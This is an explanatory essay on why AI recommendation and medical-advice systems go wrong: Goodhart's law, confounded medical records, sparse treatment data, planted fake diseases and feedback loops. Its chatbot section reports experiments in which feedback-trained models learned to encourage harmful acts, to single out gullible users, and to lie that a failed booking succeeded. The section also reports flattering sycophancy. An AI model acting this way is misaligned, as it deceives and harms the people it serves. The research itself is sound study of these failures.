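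*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the care-management tool to examine how the choice of risk factors affects which patients it identifies. Extra information can do damage when the target is wrong. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives near a hospital and costs \$8,000 a year, while the other lives far away and costs \$5,000. A model that includes distance predicts both costs correctly and ranks the nearby patient higher. Without distance, the model predicts about \$6,500 for both, which is less accurate but ranks them equally. The checklist gives a related example, a stroke model in which sinusitis, accidental injury and colon cancer screening were significant predictors. These have no bearing on strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care.

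A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It misses undiagnosed illness, and it helps to choose patients for a programme only if sicker patients benefit more. The study also did not follow the Black patients who were passed over because of their scores to see how their health changed. The tool harmed these patients if, without it, doctors would have enrolled them on their own judgement, but if there would have been no programme at all, it distributed a new benefit unfairly rather than harming them.

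### When stronger optimisation makes things worse

The health tool ranked patients badly, but its cost score was still much better than chance at finding ill people. A proxy may be useful under light optimisation and harmful under heavy optimisation. This problem is usually discussed under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out mathematically when this is true.

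Let $G$ be the true value of an option and $M$ the proxy that the system uses to rank it. Then

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between the two. This resembles the formula behind the optimizer's curse, but in that case the error came from limited data and shrank as records accumulated. Here $\xi$ would remain even with infinitely many records, because the proxy measures something else.

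The answer depends on the *tail* of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly large discrepancies become rare. Suppose true values lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, independently of $\xi$, and the system selects only options whose proxy exceeds a high threshold $m$. An option with true value $g$ gets through if its discrepancy is at least $m - g$. The best possible option is therefore more likely to get through than the worst by a factor of

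$$\frac{P(\xi \ge m-1)}{P(\xi \ge m)}.$$

With an exponential distribution, $P(\xi \ge x) = e^{-\lambda x}$, so the factor is $e^{\lambda}$ at every threshold. Raising the threshold removes good and bad options in the same proportions, so the average true value of the selected options stops improving. A normal distribution has a thinner tail, so the factor grows without limit as the threshold rises, and the best options make up a growing share of those selected.

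A power-law distribution has a heavy tail. Here $P(\xi \ge x) = (\eta/x)^{\beta-1}$, where $\eta$ is the smallest possible discrepancy and $\beta$ sets how fast the tail falls, so the factor is

$$\left(\frac{m}{m-1}\right)^{\beta-1}.$$

With $\beta = 3.5$, the best option is 5.7 times as likely as the worst to pass a threshold of 2, but only 1.3 times as likely to pass a threshold of 11. Every option needs an exceptionally large discrepancy to pass the higher threshold, and a good option needs one almost as large as a bad option does.

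The next table applies these formulas to discrepancies that all have a standard deviation of 0.1, with $\beta = 3.5$ for the power law. The correlation between the proxy and the true value is 0.94 in every column, so a developer who checked only the correlation would see no difference between the columns. The entries are the average true values of the selected options. Options chosen at random would average 0.50.

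| Share of options selected | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| One in a million | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

With a thin tail, the drawback of using a proxy is mild. The user gets less than the proxy score indicates, but stricter selection still helps or at least has no effect. With the heavy tail, a system that selects the top 10% does very well, but one that picks the best score from a million options does hardly better than chance. If the user's outside option is worth 0.60, recommendations from the top 0.1% help on average, while those from the top 0.01% do harm.

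El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit for heavy-tailed cases of selecting no smaller a share than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and goal. A correlation of 0.99 would then justify selecting the top 14% and nothing narrower. In the example above, the formula gives the top 35%, whose true value averages about 0.82, although the top 10% averages 0.92. The formula is better read as a warning that a high correlation justifies much less optimisation than people assume. Heavy tails can also be harmless. If the true values have a heavier tail than the discrepancies, the highest-scoring options are mostly the outstanding ones, and the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter.

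In all these cases the discrepancy is independent of the true value, so heavy optimisation does no worse than a random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the loss can be unlimited if the discrepancy depends on the true value. In their example, options can be arbitrarily bad, and worse options have discrepancies with heavier tails. The discrepancy still averages zero and has the same variance for every option, but as selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected options falls towards minus infinity. The danger is greatest when the worst options are also the ones whose proxy scores can be most wrong.

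El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the practical risk with a toy recommender. A simulated user has a fixed taste, but what the user asks for drifts towards whatever the system has already shown. The designers choose a setting for the recommender using a model that underestimates this drift. Across possible settings, predicted and actual satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. Yet the setting with the highest predicted satisfaction (61,099 on the model's scale) delivers only 986, while the best available setting would have delivered 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as strong evidence about real products, and it isn't, since they chose how much the model underestimates the drift. Developers would have to measure which kind of tail a real proxy has in each case.

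### Training a chatbot to please

The gap between user approval and the real worth of advice might well be of the dangerous kind. People can usually judge a recipe or a holiday plan, so their ratings of such advice are probably close to its worth. But advice to stop taking a medicine, or to go back to a drug, can delight someone who wants to hear it and do them great harm.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on such approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer, Meta, had already trained to behave safely. In each round, simulated users talked to the chatbot and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers used these ratings to train the next version. Other language models played the users.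 There were four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style talks, a user described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. The chatbot learned to encourage violence, theft and substance abuse.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked for advice. If they did it, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers concede that this set-up is unrealistic.
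- A user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed. The user could not see the error and tended to give a poor rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, however extreme.

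These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, and they also appeared in models from Google's Gemma-2 family with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. This was implausible for the therapy conversations, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth, so the researchers reduced the share of susceptible users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot gave them harmful encouragement and responded appropriately to everyone else.

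Susceptible users can be targeted even if they make up a small share of all users. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by 1 point among the susceptible 2% and lowers it by 1 point among everyone else. Sending it to all users changes the average rating by $0.02 - 0.98 = -0.96$. Sending it only to the susceptible users changes the average by $+0.02$. Training that maximises the average rating will favour even this small gain if the conversation contains clues about who is susceptible. In these experiments the clues were short descriptions of each user, which portrayed some as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. The targeting also emerged in a version where the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

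A developer could easily miss this. If only 2% of users get bad advice, average measures of safety hardly change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and instead discouraged people from booking, which is harder to detect.

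Because the researchers compared the same model before and after training, the experiment shows that training on exploitable ratings can cause this behaviour. It does not show how common exploitable ratings are, since the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users. Williams and colleagues cite a study with human evaluators, published the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the evaluators into rewarding wrong answers to factual and coding questions.

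In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the chatbot had become too flattering and agreeable. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. This is the nearest real counterpart to the simulation, but because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account cannot establish how much the ratings contributed.

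### How often chatbots take the user's side

The withdrawn update was an extreme case, but milder sycophancy was common in the products that remained on sale. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. It measured how often replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, as a share of all replies that took a clear position. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

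That figure is easy to misread. For general requests for advice, the researchers' chart gives a human endorsement rate of 39%. It labels each model with its difference from that rate, and the differences average 48. They therefore appear to be in percentage points, which would put the models' average endorsement rate at about 87%.

Models can be right to agree with a reasonable plan, so the two tests that used questionable behaviour are more informative. The first used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in all the selected posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In the second test, the models endorsed 47% of statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Reddit voters are not a neutral authority on right and wrong, but the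 researchers report similar results when paid crowdworkers were the judges.

This part of the study describes the chatbots' behaviour but cannot explain it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that training for immediate satisfaction causes it, but they did not vary the training of any model. Chatbots might also learn it from human text, in which people are often polite to those who confide in them. The percentages may not apply to current products, which are well ahead of GPT-4o and the Llama-3 models in the sample.

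In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style, with more empathy and informality but the same intended content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to produce replies like these, and tested the original and warm versions of each model on questions with checkable answers.

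The warm versions had higher error rates on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points in the main analysis, below the abstract's range of 10 to 30 points. In an example from the researchers' summary, most models correctly dismiss the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack, while a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response" to one.

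The gap between the warm and original versions was larger for vulnerable users. It grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to about 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief with the question. A wrong answer could be dangerous for someone who is upset and mistaken about a symptom.

Training of any kind can damage a model, so as a control the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model got worse at general knowledge. The warmth therefore probably caused the loss of accuracy, rather than the retraining itself.

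The target in this experiment was a style, which the models learned by imitation, so the experiment is not direct evidence about training on ratings. It does show that developers can cause sycophancy without rewarding agreement. A company that wants a friendlier product may change only the tone of its training examples and find that the product's advice has changed too.

### What agreement does to the person asking

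A sycophantic reply does no harm if the reader ignores it. To test whether people ignore such replies, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in one of four disputes. They read a reply that either supported them or did not, then wrote a message to the other party. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to take their side or not to.

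Participants whose chatbot supported them rated themselves as more in the right than those whose chatbot did not, by 25% in the live conversations and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. They were also 10% to 28% less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour. In the live conversations, the first effect was about 1 point on a seven-point scale and the second about half a point. In an exploratory analysis of the messages, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a supportive one.

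Neither a neutral tone nor a label changed this. In one experiment the researchers made the reply sound either warm or machine-like, and in another they told some participants that a person had written it. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought it came from AI, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. Telling people that advice comes from a machine would therefore do little to protect them. The tone result also helps explain the warmth experiment, where training for a friendlier style did damage because it changed the content as well.

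The experiments show that the replies caused these differences, because the researchers assigned the replies at random. It is less clear whether the replies caused harm. The experiments compared supportive replies with critical ones and had no group that received no advice, so the supportive replies may have made people more stubborn, or the critical ones may have made them more willing to apologise. The distinction matters for someone who would otherwise ask nobody. The researchers considered a neutral reply, but readers often took neutrality as approval. Some participants in the live conversations may also have been right about their conflict, in which case an apology would not have been an improvement. The study measured intentions within minutes of the advice and did not follow what happened to the relationship.

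### Are ratings the best evidence of what users want?

Participants in these experiments rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were about 13% more willing to ask it again. A defender of ratings can reasonably object that a company that overrules these preferences substitutes its own idea of a good life for the user's. Users know things about their situation that no developer does, and many want comfort as well as correction. Ratings are also plentiful and cheap to collect, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

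This is a good argument about qualities that users can see when they give the rating, such as whether a reply is clear or answers the question. It is weaker when they cannot see the result. Let $U$ be how well the advice turns out by the user's own standards, and let $I$ be what the user believes when rating it. At best, the rating measures

$$E[U \mid I].$$

Training on ratings rewards a chatbot for raising this number either by giving better advice, which raises $U$, or by changing what the user believes, which changes $I$ and can leave $U$ the same or lower.

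The booking conversations illustrate the second route without any dispute about values, since nobody wants a false confirmation of a flight. The simulated users rated it well because they did not know it was false, and they would presumably have changed the rating when they found out. A developer who rejected that rating would be respecting what the users wanted.

Sycophantic advice about a quarrel is a similar but less clear-cut case. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and those who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly influenced. If they valued the reply because they thought it was impartial, their rating is evidence that they want impartial opinions, but poor evidence that they want agreement. Some people know they are getting comfort and prefer it, so their rating accurately reflects their wishes. For these users, the case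 against sycophancy has to rest on the interests of the other person in the quarrel, or on what the users themselves will want later.

An average rating is also a poor measure of how a chatbot treats a minority. In the simulations where the minority was 2% of users, the ratings of the other 98% were good evidence of what they wanted, and the chatbot served them well. The average rose partly because the chatbot was harming the 2%.

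One response is to keep the training method but change the target, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they replaced cost. Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers look beyond short-term satisfaction to long-term outcomes. A company could ask for a rating a month after the advice, when the user knows whether the booking existed or the friend is still speaking to them. Fewer people would answer, and those who did might not be typical. Later ratings would reveal the false booking, but they would be less likely to reveal the bad advice about the quarrel. Someone who followed that advice and lost a friend may never learn that an apology would have worked, and could still give the chatbot a good rating for its support.

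## When the records leave out or distort what happened

Even when developers choose the right target, such as survival, an optimiser can give harmful advice if the records are misleading about why people survived or died.

### When doctors treat the sickest patients most

In the mid-1990s, a large US project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One model, a set of readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

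The rule described the data correctly. Doctors considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia that they usually sent patients with both straight to intensive care, and the treatment brought their death rate below the average. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept asthma patients' death rate low.

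The model estimated $E[Y \mid X]$, the chance of death under the care doctors usually gave, but the hospital needed $E[Y(0) \mid X]$, the chance of death at home. The gap between the two is largest for the patients who benefited most from treatment.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. The researchers could have corrected the asthma pattern in a network, but they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression, a simpler method that had learned the same pattern about asthma, which they could correct by changing one weight.

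Caruana and colleagues later used data on 14,199 of the pneumonia patients to fit a more accurate model, which was still readable because it mostly adds up a separate score for each risk factor. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. An expert can set such a score to zero or replace it with a positive one. But if doctors seldom sent asthmatic patients home, nobody can work out from the records how high the score should be, and Caruana noted in a talk that collecting the right data would be unethical.

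Reviewing the model with people who know how the hospital works is therefore a useful check, but it is better at catching errors that look odd. Doctors questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted what they believed, and they might well have accepted a false pattern that fitted medical opinion.

In the pneumonia data, care that the model ignored made a risk factor look protective. Confounding can also make a good treatment look harmful. Suppose doctors give a treatment mainly to severely ill patients, with these invented results:

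| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 100 | 3 (3%) | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| Severe illness | 900 | 270 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 273 (27.3%) | 1,000 | 85 (8.5%) |

Treatment lowers the death rate at both levels of illness. But if severity is missing from the records, a system sees only the bottom row, where treatment appears to add 18.8 percentage points to the risk of death. With $T = 1$ for treated patients and $T = 0$ for the others, that difference has two parts:

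$$\underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid T=1]}_{-9.2} + \underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid T=1]-E[Y(0)\mid T=0]}_{+28.0}.$$

The first part is the treatment's real effect on the people who received it. The second is how much more likely they were to die even without the treatment, a difference large enough to reverse the sign.

If the records include severity, the analyst can compare equally ill patients and average the results. Treating all 2,000 patients would give a death rate of 16.5%, against 22.5% if none were treated. If the doctor judged severity but didn't record it, nothing in the bottom row would reveal the mistake.

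A *sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain a result. Suppose 20% of treated patients and 25% of untreated patients died, and that frailty, which nobody recorded, raises the risk of death from 15% to 35% with or without treatment. A useless treatment would produce these figures if 25% of the treated patients and 50% of the untreated patients were frail. The calculation can't show whether this happened, but doctors can judge whether such a large imbalance is plausible.

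### Doses that doctors almost never gave

Comparing equally ill patients works only if some of them received each treatment. If doctors had treated no mild cases, the top row of the table would have no treated patients, and any estimate of how mild cases would have fared with treatment would come from the model's assumptions.

Sepsis treatment shows how quickly gaps in the records appear. Doctors treat sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that more than 40% of patients with septic shock, the severe form, die in hospital, and that doctors still disagree about the right balance of fluids and vasopressors. In 2018, researchers published the AI Clinician, a system that suggests doses of both using *reinforcement learning*, which searches for the sequence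 of actions with the highest total reward.

According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the developers trained the AI Clinician on 17,083 intensive-care patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and sorted patients into 750 states. Such systems typically choose among 25 dose combinations, made up of five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, where one level of each is no dose. Doctors use some of these combinations far more than others. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, doctors gave no vasopressor about 85% of the time and neither treatment about 25% of the time. All the learned policies withheld both treatments less often than the doctors did.

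A rough calculation with these figures shows how thin the data can be. If each of the 17,083 patients contributed 12 blocks, each state would contain about 270. If 15% of those blocks included vasopressors, about 40 blocks would cover 20 combinations, an average of about two each.

Suppose each of those 20 rare combinations gives a patient a 60% chance of survival, and standard care gives 80%. There is a 36% chance that both patients who received a particular combination survived, so at least one of the 20 combinations is almost certain (99.99%) to have a perfect record. An optimiser that compares raw survival rates will rank that combination above standard care. Developers can reduce the effect of chance by requiring a minimum number of records. But this doesn't correct for differences between patients, and those who received an unusual dose were probably unusual in other ways too.

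As in the earlier dose example, a standard accuracy test will not reveal the problem, because it checks predictions only for the doses that doctors gave.

The best-known evidence for the AI Clinician came from comparing patients whose doses matched its suggestions with patients whose doses did not. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* reports that mortality was significantly lower "when prescribers followed the AI Clinician's suggestions". But the developers applied the system to old records, so the prescribers could not have followed its suggestions, and their doses just happened to match them.

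Agreement of this kind can make harmful advice look good. In the table above, a system that recommended "never treat" would match the 1,000 untreated patients, of whom 8.5% died, compared with 27.3% of the treated patients. Yet following the advice for everyone would raise the overall death rate from 17.9% to 22.5%. Unlike this crude comparison, the AI Clinician's analysis accounted for recorded differences between patients, but it could not account for anything that doctors saw and did not record.

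Weighting, the method used earlier to check refugee matching, also struggles here, because treatment is a sequence of decisions. If $\pi_t$ is the probability that the doctor would choose the dose actually given in block $t$, a patient whose doses all match the policy receives the weight

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{\pi_t},$$

and a patient with even one mismatch receives none. If doctors give the recommended dose half the time, only one patient in 4,096 will match for 12 blocks in a row, or about four of the 17,083. Analysts can soften the policy so that it sometimes chooses other doses, but a few patients with enormous weights may still determine the result. Gottesman and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, advise readers to ask how many patients such an evaluation effectively rests on, and whether the system had the information that influenced the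 doctors' decisions.

More recently, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou et al., 2025) narrowed the problem to fewer choices by learning a rule only for when to add one vasopressor, vasopressin. The rule would have started the drug in 87% of patients, while doctors had started it in 31%. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment was similar to the rule's recommendations had odds of dying in hospital that were about a fifth lower. Many more patients match a rule for a single drug, so this evidence is less fragile than evidence for a sequence of 25-way choices, but it still compares patients whom doctors had chosen to treat differently.

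Only a prospective trial, which uses the advice to treat new patients and compares them with others, could settle whether the advice helps. In 2022 the editorial *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* said another learned policy for sepsis fluids was of limited use because nobody had tested it this way. The later experiment with the AI Clinician used 24 patient scenarios and measured what doctors prescribed. None of these studies randomly assigned real patients to a learned policy or to usual care, so they cannot show that following such a policy saves lives.

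The most direct check is to count how many similar patients received each recommended treatment. Statisticians call this an overlap check. Developers can also make the policy itself cautious. Bastani and colleagues describe methods that maximise a pessimistic estimate of the benefit or penalise a policy for departing from past practice. A cautious policy will be slow to recommend a rarely used treatment even when it is better, so identifying such treatments requires a trial.

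### Cases that never happened

Training examples can describe hypothetical patients instead of real ones. IBM sold Watson for Oncology to recommend cancer treatments. *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatments*, a 2018 STAT News article, reported on internal IBM documents about the system. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it on a small number of hypothetical patients, and the recommended treatments reflected the judgement of a few specialists for each type of cancer. In one example, Watson recommended a drug that carries a warning about severe bleeding for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer who was already bleeding severely. The hospital said it believed this was part of a test and did not involve a real patient.

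Invented cases can be useful for teaching a system about rare conditions, but they contain only the complications that their authors thought of. Let $q(x)$ be the share of patients of type $x$ in the training data, $p(x)$ their share in the clinic, and $L(x)$ the average cost of the system's mistakes on them. Training minimises

$$\sum_x q(x)L(x), \qquad \text{while patients bear} \qquad \sum_x p(x)L(x).$$

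If none of the lung-cancer patients invented by the specialists is bleeding, then $q(x) = 0$ for lung-cancer patients who are, and training does not penalise a dangerous recommendation for them. If the same specialists write another thousand cases and overlook bleeding again, $q(x)$ remains 0.

The invented answers are also opinions, so a system that agrees with them has learned what a few specialists would do. Testing it on more cases written by the same people would produce a high score but reveal very little. Developers would learn more by testing it on consecutive real patients at the hospital that will use it, and having other doctors judge the recommendations without knowing where they came from. This would still only measure whether doctors agree with the system, so the hospital would need to follow patients to find out which treatments worked.

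Chatbots learn from text, which anyone can publish. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and planted two blog posts and two scientific papers about it. One of the papers, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), reports a randomised trial in which blue light turned people's eyelids pink. Its listed authors do not exist, and it describes the participants as "made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding.

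Chatbots presented the disease as real within weeks. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Perplexity, an AI search service, gave its prevalence as one in 90,000 people, according to Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI*.

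Some of these answers were to direct questions about bixonimania, and others were to questions about blue light and discoloured eyelids. Both kinds of question are leading, and the reports do not record how often chatbots gave the diagnosis to someone who merely described sore eyes. The speed at which the answers appeared also suggests that some chatbots found the material by searching the web, since companies usually take much longer than a few weeks to train and release a model. Removing false documents from training data would not protect a system that can find them online when a user asks a question.

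*The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, from Straight Arrow News, found that by May 2026 Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT all answered that bixonimania was not a real disease. The preprint site had withdrawn the trial paper on 10 April, days after *Nature* published an article about the hoax, so the corrected answers are weak evidence that chatbots would recognise a fake that nobody had exposed.

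Other research suggests that such fakes remain a problem. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues, which put 3.4 million prompts to 20 language models. Existing safeguards could not reliably separate true claims from fabricated ones written in familiar clinical language. Searching for more documents that support a claim is a poor check, since a hoaxer can easily publish many. Developers can instead trace a claim to its original evidence and count the independent groups that have observed it. They can also plant harmless fakes and measure how often the chatbot repeats them.

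### Readings and results that depend on the patient

Even records of real patients receiving common treatments can mislead if an instrument works less well for some people. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and dark skin can affect the reading. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken at almost the same time. When the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring oxygen level of 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed a dangerous level, below 88%, in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients.

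A system that recommends oxygen or a hospital bed on the basis of these readings will overlook more Black patients who need it. Let $s$ be the true oxygen level, $b_g$ the instrument's average error for group $g$, and $\varepsilon$ random error. The reading is

$$r = s + b_g + \varepsilon.$$

Averaging many readings removes the random error $\varepsilon$ but leaves the group's bias $b_g$. Suppose a patient's true level is 90%, the system recommends oxygen below 92%, the oximeter reads 3 points too high for this patient's group, and the random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. With a single reading, the system will wrongly fail to recommend oxygen 69% of the time. With the average of four readings, it will do so 84% of the time, and with the average of 16, 98%.

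Developers can miss this fault if they use the oximeter reading as both the input and the target. The model then predicts the next reading accurately for everyone, so comparing error rates between groups shows no difference. Testing blood samples reveals the error because it measures oxygen in another way. Hospitals could then correct the readings, but a single correction for each racial group would be crude because skin tone varies greatly within groups. A better oximeter would prevent the error.

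Medical records can also fail to distinguish normal measurements from missing ones. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, which meant either that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it. Patients without a recorded blood test for urea, a waste product that the kidneys remove, appeared to be at lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors did not usually order the test for people who looked healthy. If a system gives advice before any doctor has seen the patient, a missing test no longer reflects a doctor's impression, and the system could wrongly rate an untested patient as low-risk.

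Researchers use the term *selective labels* when the missing value is the outcome itself. Suppose 1,000 patients have a similar-looking mole. Doctors take a biopsy from the 100 whose moles worry them most and find cancer in 30. Another 27 of the remaining 900 patients have undetected cancer. A model trained only on the biopsies would estimate a 30% risk for a new patient with such a mole, and a model that counts every untested patient as healthy would estimate 3%. The true figure is 5.7%. The first estimate could lead to needless surgery and the second to a missed cancer.

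If doctors test a share $t$ of patients and find the disease in a share $d$ of those, the true rate must lie between

$$td \quad \text{and} \quad td + (1-t).$$

Here the range is 3% to 93%. Records of a million more patients, tested in the same way, would leave it exactly as wide.

A small random sample narrows the range greatly. If the hospital followed up a random 200 of the 900 untested patients and found cancer in 3%, the estimated rate for the whole group would be 5.7%, with a margin of error of about 2 points for the untested part. Follow-up is usually easier to justify than a biopsy of someone whose mole looks harmless. Without a random sample, developers can compare doctors who test many patients with doctors who test few, if both groups see similar patients. If the doctors who test more keep finding cancers at a fairly high rate, the others are probably missing some.

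### Why more records of the same kind do not help

Random error and systematic error behave differently as records accumulate. If an estimate has a fixed bias $b$, and a single record has random variation with standard deviation $\sigma$, then with $m$ records the average squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

More records reduce the second term, so they help with the optimizer's curse and with groups that have too little data, but they don't change the first term.

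A hospital network with a million records like those in the earlier table would estimate that treatment raises the death rate by 18.8 points, with a margin of error of about 0.15 points. A randomised trial with 500 patients in each group would probably give an estimate near the true reduction of 6 points, with a margin of about 5 points. The trial's margin is over 30 times wider, but its estimate supports the right decision.

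Randomisation removes confounding and produces data on every option in the trial. But it does not correct a biased oximeter's readings, and a trial that excludes frail or elderly patients does not show how they would fare. Trials are also expensive, and doctors would refuse to take part in some, such as one that sent asthmatic patients home.

Developers can therefore reserve trials for decisions where doctors are uncertain and the records conflict with medical opinion. For other decisions, they can report how many comparable patients support each recommendation and how strong a hidden cause would have to be to reverse it. The system could also decline to rank options with little support. This would probably make it safer, though less impressive, but refusing to advise can also harm patients who have nobody else to ask.

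### Human advisers use the same records

Defenders of these systems can reply that doctors learn from the same evidence. Doctors read the same journals, use the same oximeters and never see how their patients would have done on a different drug. The fake papers on bixonimania fooled people too. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes, cited one of them. It passed peer review, and its journal retracted it only after *Nature* asked about the citation.

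Flawed data do not make an advisory system harmful if the alternative is no better. If a doctor would have trusted the same oximeter and sent the patient home, a system that gives the same advice does not make the outcome worse. Software may also be easier to correct. Once the pneumonia researchers had found the asthma pattern, they could fix the readable model by changing one number, whereas persuading thousands of doctors to drop a mistaken belief can take years.

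But doctors often know things that the records leave out. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes how the pneumonia researchers asked the project's doctors about the asthma rule. The doctors said the pattern was probably real, and they could explain it because they knew how hospitals treated patients with asthma. A doctor who sees a reassuring oximeter reading can also notice that the patient is struggling to breathe.

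In the pneumonia case, the alternative to using the models was good, because doctors were already giving asthmatic patients the care they needed. That care produced the low death rate that caused the models' error. A hospital that relied on the models would have replaced the doctors' correct judgement with that error.

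## When recommendations become the next training data

If a hospital had used the pneumonia model to send asthmatic patients home, more of them would have died, and the hospital would have recorded those deaths. Developers who refitted the model to the new records might then have noticed the error. But new data can also entrench an error, because recommendations affect which outcomes people observe.

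In a *feedback loop* of this kind, the system recommends an option, people act on the recommendation, someone logs the outcome, and developers refit the model to the updated log.

### A forecast that makes itself come true

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the loop with an invented example. In venovenous ECMO, a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. This can save people whose lungs have failed, but it takes a lot of resources and carries a real risk of complications, so the hospital in the example offers it only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025 doctors follow the model, so patients like this one don't receive ECMO,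 and they die. When developers refit the model, the predicted chance falls to 0%.

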